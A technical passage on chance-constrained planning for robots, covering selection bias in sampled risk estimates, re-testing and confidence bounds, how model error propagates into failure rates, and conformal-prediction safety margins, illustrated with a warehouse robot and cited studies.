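A planner with a chance constraint usually picks the plan with the highest reward among those that pass the test, rather than the one with the lowest estimated risk, so the proof above does not apply directly. The effect of selection is milder if reward is unrelated to risk. It can be worse if the fast plans are also the dangerous ones, as in the table, because the planner then tends to pick plans that should have failed the test. In a tree search, the selection can also happen at every level, as in Carpin's planner.

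### When the sample contains too few failures

Outside robotics, the standard way to handle a chance constraint with samples is sample average approximation. The optimizer draws N scenarios, estimates each decision's failure probability as the share of scenarios in which it fails, and finds the best decision whose share is within the limit. In *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization*, Deo and Murthy (2025) tested how well this works when the limit is strict.

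Deo and Murthy's example is a distribution network with 30 centres. The optimizer is given 1,000 samples of the demand at each centre and chooses the cheapest capacities that keep the probability of a shortfall within the limit. They repeated this 32 times and calculated how often the chosen capacities would really fall short. They used one demand distribution with a light tail, where extreme demand is very rare, and one with a heavy tail, where it is more common.

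| Permitted failures | Actual, light tail | Actual, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26.7% | 22.8% |
| 10% | 15.7% | 12.2% |
| 5% | 10.0% | 6.7% |
| 1% | 4.7% | 1.9% |
| 0.1% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.001% | 3.0% | 0.4% |

The optimizer's actual failure rate exceeded every target, and for targets below 1% the ratio between the two grew as the target fell. Deo and Murthy say the serious trouble starts when the limit permits fewer than about 10 failures in the sample, which for 1,000 samples means a limit below 1%. They also found that no setting brought the actual rate below 1 in 1,000. In the table, the actual rate stops falling well above that, at 3% in one column and 0.4% in the other. The light-tailed version had to satisfy all 30 centres at once, while the heavy-tailed version had a separate constraint for each, so the difference between the columns can't be attributed to the tails alone.

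The rate stops falling because a sample of 1,000 can't represent a failure limit below one in 1,000. Limits of 0.05% and 0.001% both allow no failures in the sample. In the light-tailed case, the optimizer's solutions had exactly the same average cost at every limit of 0.05% or lower.

A plan can meet that condition without being safe enough. If a route has a 0.05% chance of a collision and the limit is 0.01%, the expected number of collisions in 1,000 rollouts is 0.5, and the chance of seeing none is 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰, or 61%. The planner then records a risk of zero for a route whose true risk is five times the limit. Deo and Murthy say that a sample contains no failures at least half the time when the expected number is below one. That is slightly too strong, since the chance is 37% when the expected number is just under one. But a search that tests a few such routes will almost certainly find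 one with no collisions in its sample.

Deo and Murthy get past this barrier by solving the problem at a looser limit, where the sample contains enough failures, and then scaling up the solution along a trend that they derive. This suits capacities, which can grow by any factor, but it relies on the tail of the distribution keeping a regular shape. It is hard to see what scaling up would mean for a choice between two aisles.

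A planner with a simulator can simply run more rollouts. Deo and Murthy give a formula for how many it needs to estimate a failure probability of Δ to within a fraction ε of its value, with a probability of at most δ of missing by more:

N > (1 − Δ) / (Δ ε² δ).

The formula gives 49,500 rollouts for estimating a 1% failure probability to within one fifth of its value (0.8% to 1.2%) with 95% confidence. This is more than necessary because the formula makes almost no assumptions. The usual bell-curve approximation gives about 9,500. With either method, a limit ten times as strict needs about ten times as many rollouts.

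### Re-testing the chosen plan

The simplest remedy is to run the chosen plan on fresh rollouts and ignore the ones the search used. The new rollouts did not influence the choice, so their failure rate is an unbiased estimate, however many plans the search compared.

The builder has to decide how many failures the re-test may contain. Let β be the highest acceptable chance that a plan over the limit gets through. If the re-test permits no failures, it needs

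N ≥ ln(1/β) / −ln(1 − Δ)

rollouts. For Δ = 1% and β = 5%, N is 299. A 3% plan would pass this test about once in 9,000 attempts.

The test also often rejects good plans. A plan with a true risk of 0.5% passes only 22% of the time. Using more rollouts can reduce these false rejections. A test that permits 5 failures in 1,049 rollouts has the same β, and the 0.5% plan passes it 57% of the time.

Cannon (2017), in *Chance-constrained optimization with tight confidence bounds*, analyses a two-stage procedure of this kind, which solves the problem on one set of samples and then counts violations on additional ones. For convex problems, he shows that the first set can also count towards the test, after a correction for the few samples that determined the solution. A choice between passing an obstacle on the left or on the right makes the problem non-convex, because the average of the two paths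 goes through the obstacle. Most robot planners should therefore count only the fresh rollouts. *Optimization for One, Feasibility for Most* (2026) bases its search on separating optimization from testing. It generates candidates by solving single-scenario problems, which take little computation, and separately evaluates how often each candidate would fail.

Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, point out that splitting samples in this way leaves fewer for finding a good decision. They propose estimating the optimistic bias with a formula and removing it. Their objection matters when the samples are scarce recordings, but less so when a simulator can produce new ones with more computing time.

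Re-testing becomes unreliable if the planner repeats it until a plan passes. A plan just over the limit has a 5% chance of passing one re-test, but if the planner re-tests 20 such plans, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Re-testing the same plan after it fails has the same effect. The planner should have a fixed number of attempts and use a smaller β for each. With up to ten attempts at β = 0.5%, each clean re-test takes 528 rollouts.

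Replanning increases the number of rollouts needed. A robot that chooses a new plan at each of 60 steps needs at least 60 re-tests per delivery. Keeping the chance of any wrong acceptance during the delivery at 5% takes 706 clean rollouts per re-test, or about 42,000 in total.

### Dividing the permitted error among the candidates

The alternative is to make the original test strict enough to account for the selection. If the search compares K plans, the planner tests each one with an error probability of β/K. The K error probabilities add up to β, just as per-step limits can add up to a limit on the whole run, so the chance that any unsafe plan passes is at most β. In the formula for a clean test, ln(1/β) becomes ln(K/β).

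Kim and Jang (2026), in *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates*, use this approach to choose from a fixed list of strategies, such as maintenance schedules that must stay within a budget of crew-hours. They note that the number of rollouts needed per plan grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates. For a 1% limit and β = 5%, if no rollout fails, each plan needs 597 rollouts with 20 candidates, 986 with 1,000, and 1,673 with a million.

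K must count every plan the search could have returned, including those it never tested. With four possible commands at each of 60 steps, there are 4⁶⁰ command sequences, so each tested plan needs 8,575 clean rollouts. Plans that react to what the robot observes are far more numerous. If plans contain continuous quantities such as speeds, K is infinite and the builder needs a different measure of how much freedom the search has. *A Sample Approximation Approach for Optimization with Probabilistic Constraints* (Luedtke and Ahmed, 2007) quotes a formula for convex problems that uses the number of adjustable quantities instead. With ten such quantities, a 1% limit and β = 5%, the formula requires about 11,200 scenarios, and the chosen decision must succeed in all of them.

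*Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Liu, Van Parys and Lam, 2023) explains why such strict conditions are necessary. Even if a bound holds with high probability for each plan separately, the search may select a plan for which it fails, so the bound has to hold for all plans at once. The paper also warns that general formulas for this can produce a larger safety margin than a particular problem needs. This is a good reason to prefer a re-test when the planner can run one.

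### Using an upper confidence limit

Some planners could keep their search as it is and compare an upper confidence limit, instead of the average, with the allowed failure probability. This upper limit is the highest failure probability at which the chance of seeing the observed number of failures or fewer is still at least β. After one failure in 100 rollouts, the average is 1%, but the 95% upper limit (β = 0.05) is 4.7%. After 4 collisions in 500 rollouts, the upper limit is about 1.8%, so the planner would have rejected the robot's first route.

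This is the re-test calculation in another form, and it needs as many rollouts. Even after 100 rollouts with no failures, the upper limit on a plan's failure rate is 3%, and a plan needs at least 299 rollouts to pass a 1% limit. Plans that the search tried only a few times therefore can't pass. If the planner applies the upper limit to all its candidates, it still has to use β/K.

The common shortcut of adding a multiple of the estimated standard error fails when a plan has no failures in the sample, which is when a margin matters most. The estimated standard error is then zero, so the shortcut adds nothing. The binomial calculation avoids this problem and also applies to counts of real failures.

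### Setting a stricter internal limit

A builder can also have the search aim for a lower failure probability than the one that the system must meet. Luedtke and Ahmed study this for sample average approximation. If the internal limit is α and the real one is Δ, a plan that is over the real limit can pass only if its estimate is too low by more than Δ − α. They use Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far a sample average can stray from its true value. Applying it to K candidates gives

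N ≥ ln(K/β) / (2(Δ − α)²).

For Δ = 1%, α = 0.5%, K = 20 and β = 5%, this is about 120,000 rollouts per plan. Hoeffding's inequality is very loose for rare events, and a version that accounts for their rarity brings the number below 4,000. Reward also falls, because the planner now turns down plans with a true risk between 0.5% and 1%.

Lowering the limit without checking the sample size may not be enough. In *N(CO)²*, Saeed, Zuzuárregui and Carpin (2026) compared planners on Carpin's reward-collecting problem, in which the robot fails if it exceeds its travel budget. The planners used the true distribution of travel costs, so model error did not contribute to the failures. One planner, an exact optimizer, used 100 samples of the cost of each leg. Following its designers' advice, Saeed and colleagues gave it an internal limit of 5% when the real limit was 10%, and 1% when the real limit was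 5%. It still exceeded the real limit in nine of twelve test cases, with failure rates of up to 16% under the 10% limit and 11% under the 5% limit.

This is unsurprising, because a route with a true risk of 16% has 5 or fewer failures in 100 samples about once in 1,500 tests, and on a map with 150 sites an optimizer chooses from vastly more routes than that. Saeed and colleagues' planner also used 100 samples, with no stricter limit, and was never more than one percentage point over the limit. This is probably partly because it builds a route one site at a time and draws new cost samples after accepting each site, so a lucky draw that got a site accepted does not affect later checks.

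### Adjusting estimates with past experience

Smith and Winkler recommend treating each estimate as noisy evidence and combining it with what the decision maker expected beforehand. Suppose earlier re-tests have shown that the plans this search proposes typically fail about 3% of the time, and the builder gives that experience the weight of 100 rollouts with 3 failures. A new plan with 1 failure in 100 rollouts then has an adjusted estimate of 4/200, or 2%, and does not pass.

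This needs no extra rollouts for the new plan, and it removes the average disappointment if the prior expectations are accurate. Ben-Haim asks where those expectations are supposed to come from. A planner that makes thousands of similar decisions can learn them from its log of re-tests, but those expectations may be wrong in a new building. Even an accurate adjustment corrects only the average, so a plan with an adjusted estimate of 0.9% may well have a true risk above 1%.

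### What the remedies cost

The table assumes a 1% limit and a 5% chance of accepting a plan that exceeds it.

| Remedy | Rollouts per tested plan | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Re-test the chosen plan, no failures permitted | 299 | 299 |
| Re-test the chosen plan, up to 5 failures permitted | 1,049 | 1,049 |
| Divide the error among 20 candidates, no failures permitted | 597 | 11,940 |
| Divide the error among 1,000 candidates, no failures permitted | 986 | 986,000 |
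| Internal limit of 0.5%, 20 candidates | just under 4,000 | about 77,000 |

The re-testing totals do not include the rollouts used in the search. Those can be few and noisy without weakening the guarantee, but if they are too noisy, the search will produce many plans that fail the re-test.

All these rollouts come from the model, so they can only bring the estimate closer to the model failure probability. A million rollouts without a failure give a 95% upper confidence limit of 0.0003%, but that limit does not cover events the model leaves out. A re-test also can't expose a plan the search chose because of a systematic mistake in the model, since the fresh rollouts repeat the mistake.

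## Working out how far model error can move the failure rate

If a builder can bound the model's error on a single step, they can also calculate a bound on the gap between the modelled failure probability and the true failure rate.

### From one wrong step to a wrong failure rate

The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. In the robot's model, a move goes straight with probability 99.4% and slips left or right with probability 0.3% each. On the polished floor, the probabilities are 98.4%, 0.8% and 0.8%. The two distributions differ most on whether the robot slips, which has a probability of 0.6% in the model and 1.6% in reality. The total variation distance is therefore 1 percentage point, or 0.01.

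Now fix a policy, a rule that gives the robot's action in every situation. Suppose that wherever this policy can lead, the model's distribution for the next step is within a total variation distance ε of the true one. Then, over T steps,

|true failure probability − model failure probability| ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^T ≤ Tε.

Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, proved this for Markov chains, in which the next step depends only on the current state. Fixing the policy turns the planner's model into such a chain.

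A coupling argument, which links the random events in two worlds, explains the inequality. Suppose two robots start in the same place and follow the same policy, one in the model and one in the real warehouse. While they are in the same place, the distributions for their next moves overlap in at least 1 − ε of their probability. On the polished floor, the overlap is 98.4% + 0.3% + 0.3% = 99%. The two moves can therefore be drawn jointly so that they match with probability at least 1 − ε, while each robot still follows its own distribution. As long as the moves match, the robots stay in the same place and the policy gives them the same command. They are still together after T steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^T. If they are, either both have failed or neither has, so only runs in which they separate can make the failure probabilities differ.

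Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, use the same overlap argument and explain why the simpler limit Tε can be loose. Tε adds another ε of misplaced probability at every step, even after the total has passed 100%. With ε = 0.05 and T = 50, Tε is 250%, while the sharper formula gives 92%. They measure model error by summing the absolute differences in probability over all outcomes, which is twice the total variation distance, so anyone who takes a value of ε from a paper should check how it is defined.

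Even a very accurate model can leave a large gap between the modelled and true failure rates. With ε = 0.001 and T = 50, the limit on this gap is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or 4.9 percentage points. A plan with a modelled failure probability of 1% could then have a true failure probability of up to 5.9%.

A wrong estimate of the risk per step can produce a gap nearly as large as the inequality permits. If the modelled risk of a collision is 0.02% per step, a 50-step plan has a modelled failure probability of 1%. If the true risk is 0.1% per step, the plan fails 4.9% of the time. For this single-step error of 0.08 percentage points, the inequality permits a gap of 3.9 points, which is also the actual gap. If the two risks were swapped, the planner would reject a plan that met its 1% limit.

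### Tightening the worst case

Bian and Abate show that no smaller limit holds in general. In their example, one chain never fails and the other fails with probability ε at every step, as happens when a model leaves out a way of failing.

For many other errors, the limit is far larger than the real gap. On the polished floor, ε is 0.01, so the inequality allows a gap of 45 points over a 60-step delivery. The real gap for the five-cell route was 2.5 points, because most slips happen where the robot can recover. A builder who knows this can count only slips toward a shelf in the five shelf-side cells. The model's probability for such a slip is off by 0.5 points in each cell, which gives a limit of 1 − 0.995⁵, or 2.5 points.

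*Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives a general version of this refinement, which weights each prediction error by how often the policy actually meets the situation and by how much the predicted consequences vary among the possible next states. For a failure probability, an error matters only if it shifts probability between next states with different later risks. A model that is always wrong about whether the warehouse lights are on has a total variation distance of 1, the maximum, but may still give every plan the right failure probability.

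Ignoring details is risky when they affect what happens later. Bian and Abate construct two starting states that look the same if a group of intermediate states is treated as one, but one is certain to reach a given outcome within two steps and the other never reaches it. In the warehouse, a model that treats the whole aisle as one state might correctly predict that the robot will be there but not whether it will be in the middle or against the shelf, so the prediction doesn't help in judging the risk of a collision.

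Proving that ε is small everywhere takes a lot of data. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) use a model to check an agent's proposed actions and replace those that are too risky. For these checks to remain valid in the real environment, they require a total variation distance of at most ε′/H, where H is the horizon and ε′ is an allowance no larger than the permitted risk. Every combination of state and action must be visited a number of times that grows with (H/ε′)². For 60 steps and an allowance of 0.5%, that term is 144 million, and it is multiplied by further factors that include the number of states.

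Prior knowledge can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. If one slip rate applies to the whole floor, the builder can pool all the moves. To keep the error for the five-cell route within about 0.5 percentage points, the builder needs to know the slip rate to within 0.2 points. If the true rate is 1.6%, about 15,000 moves, or 250 deliveries, are enough for that with 95% confidence. But the calculation is wrong if the floor is more slippery beside the shelves than elsewhere.

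### Why a low average error is not enough

Developers usually report a model's average error on recorded data, but the inequality requires a limit on the error everywhere the plan goes. Failures often happen in places the recordings barely cover.

Suppose 5 of 100,000 recorded moves cross a ramp at the loading bay. The model predicts no collisions there, but the real robot hits the door frame on one crossing in five. If the model is perfect everywhere else, its average total variation distance over the recorded moves is 0.001%. Using this average as ε would give a gap of at most 0.06 percentage points over 60 steps, yet any route over the ramp fails at least 20% of the time.

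Training can also remove the information needed to recognize danger. Wang and colleagues point out that two histories may be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in something the planner needs to know to act safely. A model trained mainly to predict delivery times might treat a parked trolley and a person standing still as the same obstacle.

#### Errors that feed on themselves

In a rollout, each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction. If every step adds a position error of at most e and multiplies the existing error by at most L, the error after H steps is at most

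e(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)).

When L is above 1, this bound grows roughly like eL^H/(L − 1), the form given in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). With an error of 1 mm per step over 60 steps, the bound is 60 mm if L = 1 and about 3 metres if L = 1.1. If L = 0.9, the motion corrects itself and the error stays below 10 mm.

Total variation is a poor measure of small errors in continuous positions. Suppose the robot's position after a step varies around its average with a standard deviation of 10 mm, and the model's average is off by 1 mm. The total variation distance is then 4%, and over 60 steps the inequality allows the modelled and true failure rates to differ by up to 91 percentage points. A builder learns more by tracking the distance between predicted and real paths over the full horizon.

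*SmallWorlds* (2025) compared four models over increasingly long rollouts. MoSim had relatively low error over short rollouts, but its error grew exponentially as they lengthened. The other three models' error grew less. Error even fell in a task with a spinning object, probably because the object came to rest and became easy to predict. According to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), long rollouts are especially fragile when objects touch, because the motion can change abruptly. For example, an error of a few millimetres can make a model predict that a parcel will clear a shelf when its corner will actually catch.

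*Imagined Rollouts are Kinematic, Not Dynamic* (2026) argues that the term "compounding error" does not specify which kind of error compounds. The paper distinguishes the pattern of a motion, such as position and speed over time, from the mass, friction and contact that produce it. A model could continue a trolley's path smoothly and still be wrong about what happens when it hits something.

#### Errors that persist from step to step

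Suppose each robot's wheels pull it slightly to one side. The pull is constant for any one robot but varies across the fleet, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1 mm per step. After 60 steps without correction, the sideways drift has a standard deviation of 60 mm. If the model instead draws a new random pull at every step, the pulls mostly cancel out, and the standard deviation is 7.7 mm. If there is a shelf 30 mm to one side, the chance that the robot has drifted that far by the last step is 31% in reality and 0.005% in the model.

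Testing single-step predictions across the fleet would not reveal this error, because the spread of the pull at any one step is correct. Hewing, Arcari and colleagues (2019), in *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, describe the same problem in Gaussian processes, a common type of learned model that predicts an average and an uncertainty for each step. Many planning methods treat this uncertainty as new, independent noise at each step, although much of it concerns a fixed fact that the model has not learned. PILCO, a well-known method described in *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control* (2015), has this weakness. The 2015 paper acknowledges that treating model uncertainty as noise can lead to underestimating that uncertainty.

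The remedy is to draw one possible version of the world for each rollout and keep it until the rollout ends. The exact method that Hewing and colleagues describe requires computation that grows with the cube of the horizon. An approximate version requires computation that grows only in proportion to the horizon, and it gave almost identical results in their simple examples. *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025) warns that sampling whole trajectories remains difficult over long horizons.

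Correlation between steps can lower the risk, as with the hidden trolley that causes either two collisions or none. But it can also raise the risk, so the builder can't assume that treating steps as independent is cautious.

### Which errors more data can reveal

Wrong parameters are usually the easiest error to find. In 1,000 moves, or about 17 deliveries, the robot's model predicts 6 slips, but on the polished floor the robot slips about 16 times. An ordinary log of moves is enough to show the difference, if it was recorded on the floor where the robot will work.

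Errors in the noise model are harder to find if they involve rare, large deviations. Suppose the robot's sideways movement usually follows the model's bell curve, with a standard deviation of 10 mm, but one move in 10,000 throws it 50 mm off course when a wheel catches a joint in the floor. Under the bell curve, such a jump is almost impossible. The jumps barely change the measured standard deviation, and the builder needs about 30,000 moves for a 95% chance of recording even one. Yet they occur in 0.6% of deliveries, which matters if the failure limit is 1%. More data can correct the noise model, but it doesn't reduce the noise itself.

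An error in the observation model may not show up in the robot's own log. In the earlier example, the camera missed 20% of trolleys instead of the assumed 2%, but in the log a missed trolley looks the same as a clear aisle. To find the error, the builder needs an independent record of where the trolleys were, perhaps from a second sensor or a planned test. *Simplifying Complex Observation Models in Continuous POMDP Planning* (2023) bounds the effect of such an error by adding up the expected total variation distances between the two observation models. With a trolley present 10% of the time, the distance for one look is 18% when there is a trolley and zero when there isn't, so the expected distance is 1.8%. If the robot hits every trolley the camera misses, the collision probability is 2% instead of 0.2%, a gap of 1.8 percentage points, which equals the expected distance.

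The hardest case is a failure mode missing from the model. More data helps only if the failure happens during recording and shows up in the recorded variables. Even then, a model with no variable for people can treat a collision with a person only as unexplained noise. In *Learning Model Preconditions for Planning with Multiple Models*, LaGrassa and Kroemer (2022) used a robot arm and multiple models, including a simple one that assumed a gripped steel rod stays rigidly attached, although a heavy rod can turn or fall. They trained a small network on real executions to predict how far each model's forecast would be from the result, penalizing underestimates more than overestimates. Such a network can find where a model is unreliable without identifying the cause, but only if the executions include similar situations.

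Some of the necessary data may be unsafe to collect. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) prove that a robot can learn its dynamics to a chosen tolerance in finite time while staying safe with high probability. The proof assumes that the noise is bounded and that the dynamics are smooth, with a known limit on their complexity. The noise also limits how small the tolerance can be. The guarantee does not cover safe behaviours that the robot could discover only by first trying ones that might be unsafe.

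### What the SALT study found

In *Beyond One-Step Accuracy*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether better single-step prediction leads to better plans. They compared an existing model, LeWM, with their own, SALT. Both compress a camera image into 192 numbers and predict how an action will change those numbers. SALT restricts each action's effect to a linear transformation plus a shift, which makes the growth of errors easier to calculate. Its training feeds predictions back into the model for five steps, as planning does, while LeWM's training uses single steps.

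SALT's single-step error was 1.5 to 2.2 times that of LeWM in four simulated environments, yet its average success rate was 92.7%, compared with 82.7% for LeWM. In an object-pushing task, SALT's predictions were worse than LeWM's for the first four steps and better after that. Over 20 steps, SALT's error grew by a factor of 6.3, while LeWM's grew by a factor of 12.8. Slower error growth may not explain every gain, because SALT had its largest advantage in a task where a robot arm moves a cube, and there the two models had similar rollout errors over much of the horizon.

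Zhang and colleagues examined the cube task more closely in a separate test, running 150 episodes per model with the same starting positions and goals for both. The planner repeatedly samples action sequences, keeps those with the lowest predicted cost and samples new ones near them. The cost is the squared distance between the predicted final state and the goal, each of which the model represents as 192 numbers. After 30 rounds, the planner carries out the best sequence, then plans again from the new image.

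For each failed episode, Zhang and colleagues divided the average cost of the best candidates in the first round of replanning by the average cost of the best candidates just before execution. If the ratio was above 5, they counted the episode as a mismatch failure, because the plan had looked good before execution but the situation looked much worse afterwards.

| Outcome in 150 episodes | LeWM | SALT |
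|---|---|---|
| Failed, predicted cost jumped | 35 (23.3%) | 3 (2.0%) |
| Failed, no such jump | 17 (11.3%) | 6 (4.0%) |
| Succeeded | 98 (65.3%) | 141 (94.0%) |

SALT succeeded in 43 episodes where LeWM failed, and LeWM never succeeded where SALT failed. Both used the same planner, so changing the model made a large difference. The comparison can't separate the effect of SALT's structure from that of its training. It also used only one trained model of each kind, so luck in training may have contributed.

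The ratio is weaker evidence about the cause of any single failure. Both costs come from the same model, and neither measures the cube's real position. The cost before execution comes from the last of 30 rounds of optimization, and the later cost comes from the first round of a new search, so the ratio could exceed 1 even if every prediction were correct. Zhang and colleagues also chose the threshold of 5 from a gap in LeWM's results, but SALT's costs are on a different internal scale, so the same ratio may not indicate an equally serious error.

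A failure without a jump does not rule out model error either. The model may have misread the new image as well, or the cost may have been high from the start because the planner found no good plan. Failures without a jump made up a third of LeWM's total and two thirds of SALT's, so a monitor that detected only jumps would miss a larger share of failures with SALT, the better model.

A system can also fail when its model correctly predicts that a plan is unsafe. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) reports that between a fifth and a quarter of test episodes ended in a safety violation. Most of these violations followed a plan that the model had flagged as unsafe. The system had no fallback for such steps, so a more accurate model might have changed little in those episodes.

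Zhu and colleagues prove that a record of failures, however long, may not be enough to determine how much the model and the planner's decision rule each contributed. In their construction, the two explanations differ only in what would have happened after actions that the system never tried. Telling them apart requires an intervention. In a simulated test, the builder can run the same planner once with the learned model and once with the test simulator in its place, and compare the failure rates. The planner can fail less often with the learned model, because a model's mistakes sometimes lead a limited planner to avoid a bad decision.

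## Correcting the bound with data from real executions

A builder who doesn't know where the model is wrong can still measure how far real runs stray from the model's predictions. Split conformal prediction turns those measurements into a safety margin, and the planner keeps at least that far from every obstacle. The method needs no description of the real dynamics and works with any model, although a bad model leads to a large margin.

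### From recorded errors to a margin

The procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the model and a score that measures how wrong a prediction was. For a robot, the score can be the greatest distance between its predicted and real positions at any moment of a run.
2. Choose the permitted failure rate α.
3. Execute n plans in the real system and score each one.
4. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
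5. Use q as the margin for new plans.

The score of the next run is then at most q with probability at least 1 − α.

Suppose the warehouse robot makes 99 test deliveries on the polished floor and α is 5%. The margin is the 95th smallest deviation, which the builder can find without knowing the slip rate. The robot slips at least once in 62% of 60-step deliveries, and a slip puts it one cell away from its predicted path, so the margin will almost certainly be one cell. The planner must then leave a free cell between its path and every shelf.

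The guarantee follows from counting ranks. If the next delivery resembles the 99 test deliveries, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 5% chance of being among the five largest.

"Resembles" here means that the new delivery is exchangeable with the test deliveries, so swapping it with any one of them would not change their joint distribution. Independent runs under unchanged conditions are exchangeable. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (Marques and Berenson, 2026) gives the example of a car that must have crossed some ice during calibration before its margin can account for icy roads. If someone polishes the warehouse floor after the test deliveries, the guarantee no longer holds. It may also fail if the planner starts choosing different kinds of plans.

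The builder also needs to choose the model before calibrating, using separate data. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) includes an exercise in which someone compares two models on the calibration data and keeps the one with the lower error. The guarantee then no longer holds, because the comparison favours a model whose error happened to be low on those runs.

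The method also needs at least 1/α − 1 runs, which is 19 for a 5% failure rate and 99 for 1%. With fewer runs, the required position lies beyond the end of the list, so the margin is infinite.

A margin can be much stricter than the failure limit requires. The five-cell route past the shelves fails in about 4% of deliveries on the polished floor, so it satisfies a 5% limit. The one-cell margin still rules it out, because a harmless slip in an open aisle affects the score as much as a slip into a shelf.

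### Planning in a smaller free space

The planner will use the margin for plans that nobody has executed before. Natraj and colleagues deal with this by scoring whole planning problems instead of single plans. A problem consists of a map with obstacles, a starting point, a goal region and a time limit. Its score is

R = the largest distance between the real and predicted states, over all time steps and over all plans that succeed in the model.

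They collect one such score for each calibration problem and take the quantile q as before. For a new problem from the same population, with probability at least 1 − α, every plan that succeeds in the model stays within q of its prediction when executed.

The planner then solves a tightened problem, in which it must stay at least q from any obstacle or boundary and end at least q inside the edge of the goal. With q = 0.3 metres, a corridor 2 metres wide shrinks to 1.4 metres. Any planner that can solve the tightened problem can be used.

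A plan that solves the tightened problem also solves the original one in the model, so it is one of the plans the score covers. Its real path therefore stays within q of the predicted path with probability at least 1 − α. When it does, the real run succeeds, because everything within q of the predicted path is free space and everything within q of the predicted end point is in the goal.

The bound takes the worst case over all plans, so it holds for all of them at once. The planner can therefore search freely without invalidating the bound.

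#### The quadrotor and the slow car

Natraj and colleagues tested the method on two simulated systems. One was a car that drove 5% to 20% slower than its model predicted. The other was a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, moving in a vertical plane. Its model was a neural network trained on flights without disturbances, but the quadrotor itself was subject to random ones. Each problem had five round obstacles in a square with sides of 25 units, and the goal was a circle with a radius of 5 units. They used 100 calibration problems for each system and 100 new problems for testing.

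For the quadrotor, plans made using the model without a margin completed about 55% of the tasks. Adding the margin for a 30% success guarantee raised this to about 80%, and the margin for a 90% guarantee raised it to 100%. These rates exceed the guaranteed levels partly because a quadrotor that strays outside the margin fails only if it hits something or misses the goal.

Even with no failures on 100 problems, the true failure rate could be up to 3%, at 95% confidence. The strictest setting allowed 10% failures, so the experiment provides little evidence of how the method would perform with a 1% limit.

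These completion rates include only problems for which the planner found a plan. If a planner solved 80 of 100 problems and the robot completed all 80 plans, the completion rate would be 100%, but a delivery company would count the 20 unsolved problems as parcels that didn't arrive. As the margin grows, the free space and the goal shrink, and the planner finds plans for fewer problems. Natraj and colleagues call this loss moderate for the car and say that the planner's success rate "remains high" for the quadrotor.

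Leaving out the unsolved problems also weakens the guarantee for executed plans. The theorem limits how often the prediction error exceeds the margin across all problems, but those errors could all fall on problems the planner solves. With a 90% guarantee and a planner that solves 60% of problems, up to 10 in every 60 executed plans (17%) could fail. The real figure may well be lower, since the problems the planner can solve probably have more open space. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) develops a version of conformal prediction whose coverage holds for the selected cases, which is closer to what an operator wants to know about executed plans.

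A margin can restrict the planner more than necessary when the model's error is simple, as it is for the car. The car turns exactly as predicted but drives more slowly, so its real path is a smaller copy of the predicted one. Its position error is the fractional slowdown multiplied by its predicted distance from the start. If the car is 20% slower, a plan that should end 20 units away ends 4 units off. A 4-unit margin would reduce the goal's radius from 5 units to 1, leaving 4% of its area. The planner would also have to keep 4 units from obstacles at the first step, when the error is still close to zero. It would be better to use a few runs to correct the speed in the model, and then calibrate the remaining error on fresh runs.

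#### Collecting the calibration runs

The calibration runs can be dangerous. Natraj and colleagues used 10 plans for each of 100 problems, so each system needed 1,000 executions. The planner made those plans using the model alone, without a margin. If a physical quadrotor completed only 55% of them, it would hit something or miss the goal in hundreds of runs.

A builder can avoid most of the damage by running the plans in an empty hall, with the obstacles only on the map, because the score can be computed from the robot's position without a real collision. This doesn't work if real obstacles would change how the robot moves, as a wall does when it disturbs the air around a drone. The builder should also measure positions with an external system, because a robot that misjudges its own position may record too small a deviation.

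Tests on physical robots support an older kind of margin. Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Safety and Robustness Guarantees for Feedback Motion Planning*, applied extreme value theory to the errors of a learned model. This theory estimates the maximum of a quantity from the maxima of many batches of samples. They used it to calculate a tube around each plan that should contain the real path. A wheeled robot driving among barrels hit one in 6 of 15 runs when the planner ignored the tube, and in none of 24 runs when the planner kept the whole tube clear. The runs repeated five plans in one group and eight in the other, so they are weaker evidence than 39 separate plans would be.

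The bound applies only in a region near the recorded data, so the planner has to stay inside that region. The bound also assumes that the noise has a maximum. The whole guarantee has 95% confidence, because it needs five estimated constants to be right and each has 99% confidence. The planner found no plans across a patch of rough ground, where the predicted errors made the tube too wide.

### When ten plans stand in for all of them

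The proof requires the maximum over all plans that succeed in the model, but nobody can execute them all. Natraj and colleagues approximate this worst case with the maximum over 10 plans per problem, and this approximation is the weakest point of the method in practice.

The approximation does little harm if the planner in use generates plans the same way the 10 plans were generated. One more such plan tends to deviate less than the worst of 10, so a margin that covers the largest deviation covers that plan's deviation at least as often. At every setting in the experiments, the real path stayed within the margin more often than the guarantee required.

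That result depends on the planner, though. Natraj and colleagues used RRT, which grows a tree of random motions until one reaches the goal. RRT doesn't optimize its plans, so it has little tendency to favour plans that rely on the model's mistakes.

Suppose that in every problem one plan in 200 crosses a slippery patch and ends up far from its prediction, while all the others stay close. Ten random plans will include a slippery one in about 5% of problems. With 100 calibration problems and a 90% guarantee, the margin is the 91st smallest score, so it is large only if at least 10 problems have large scores. On average about 5 will, so the margin will usually be small.

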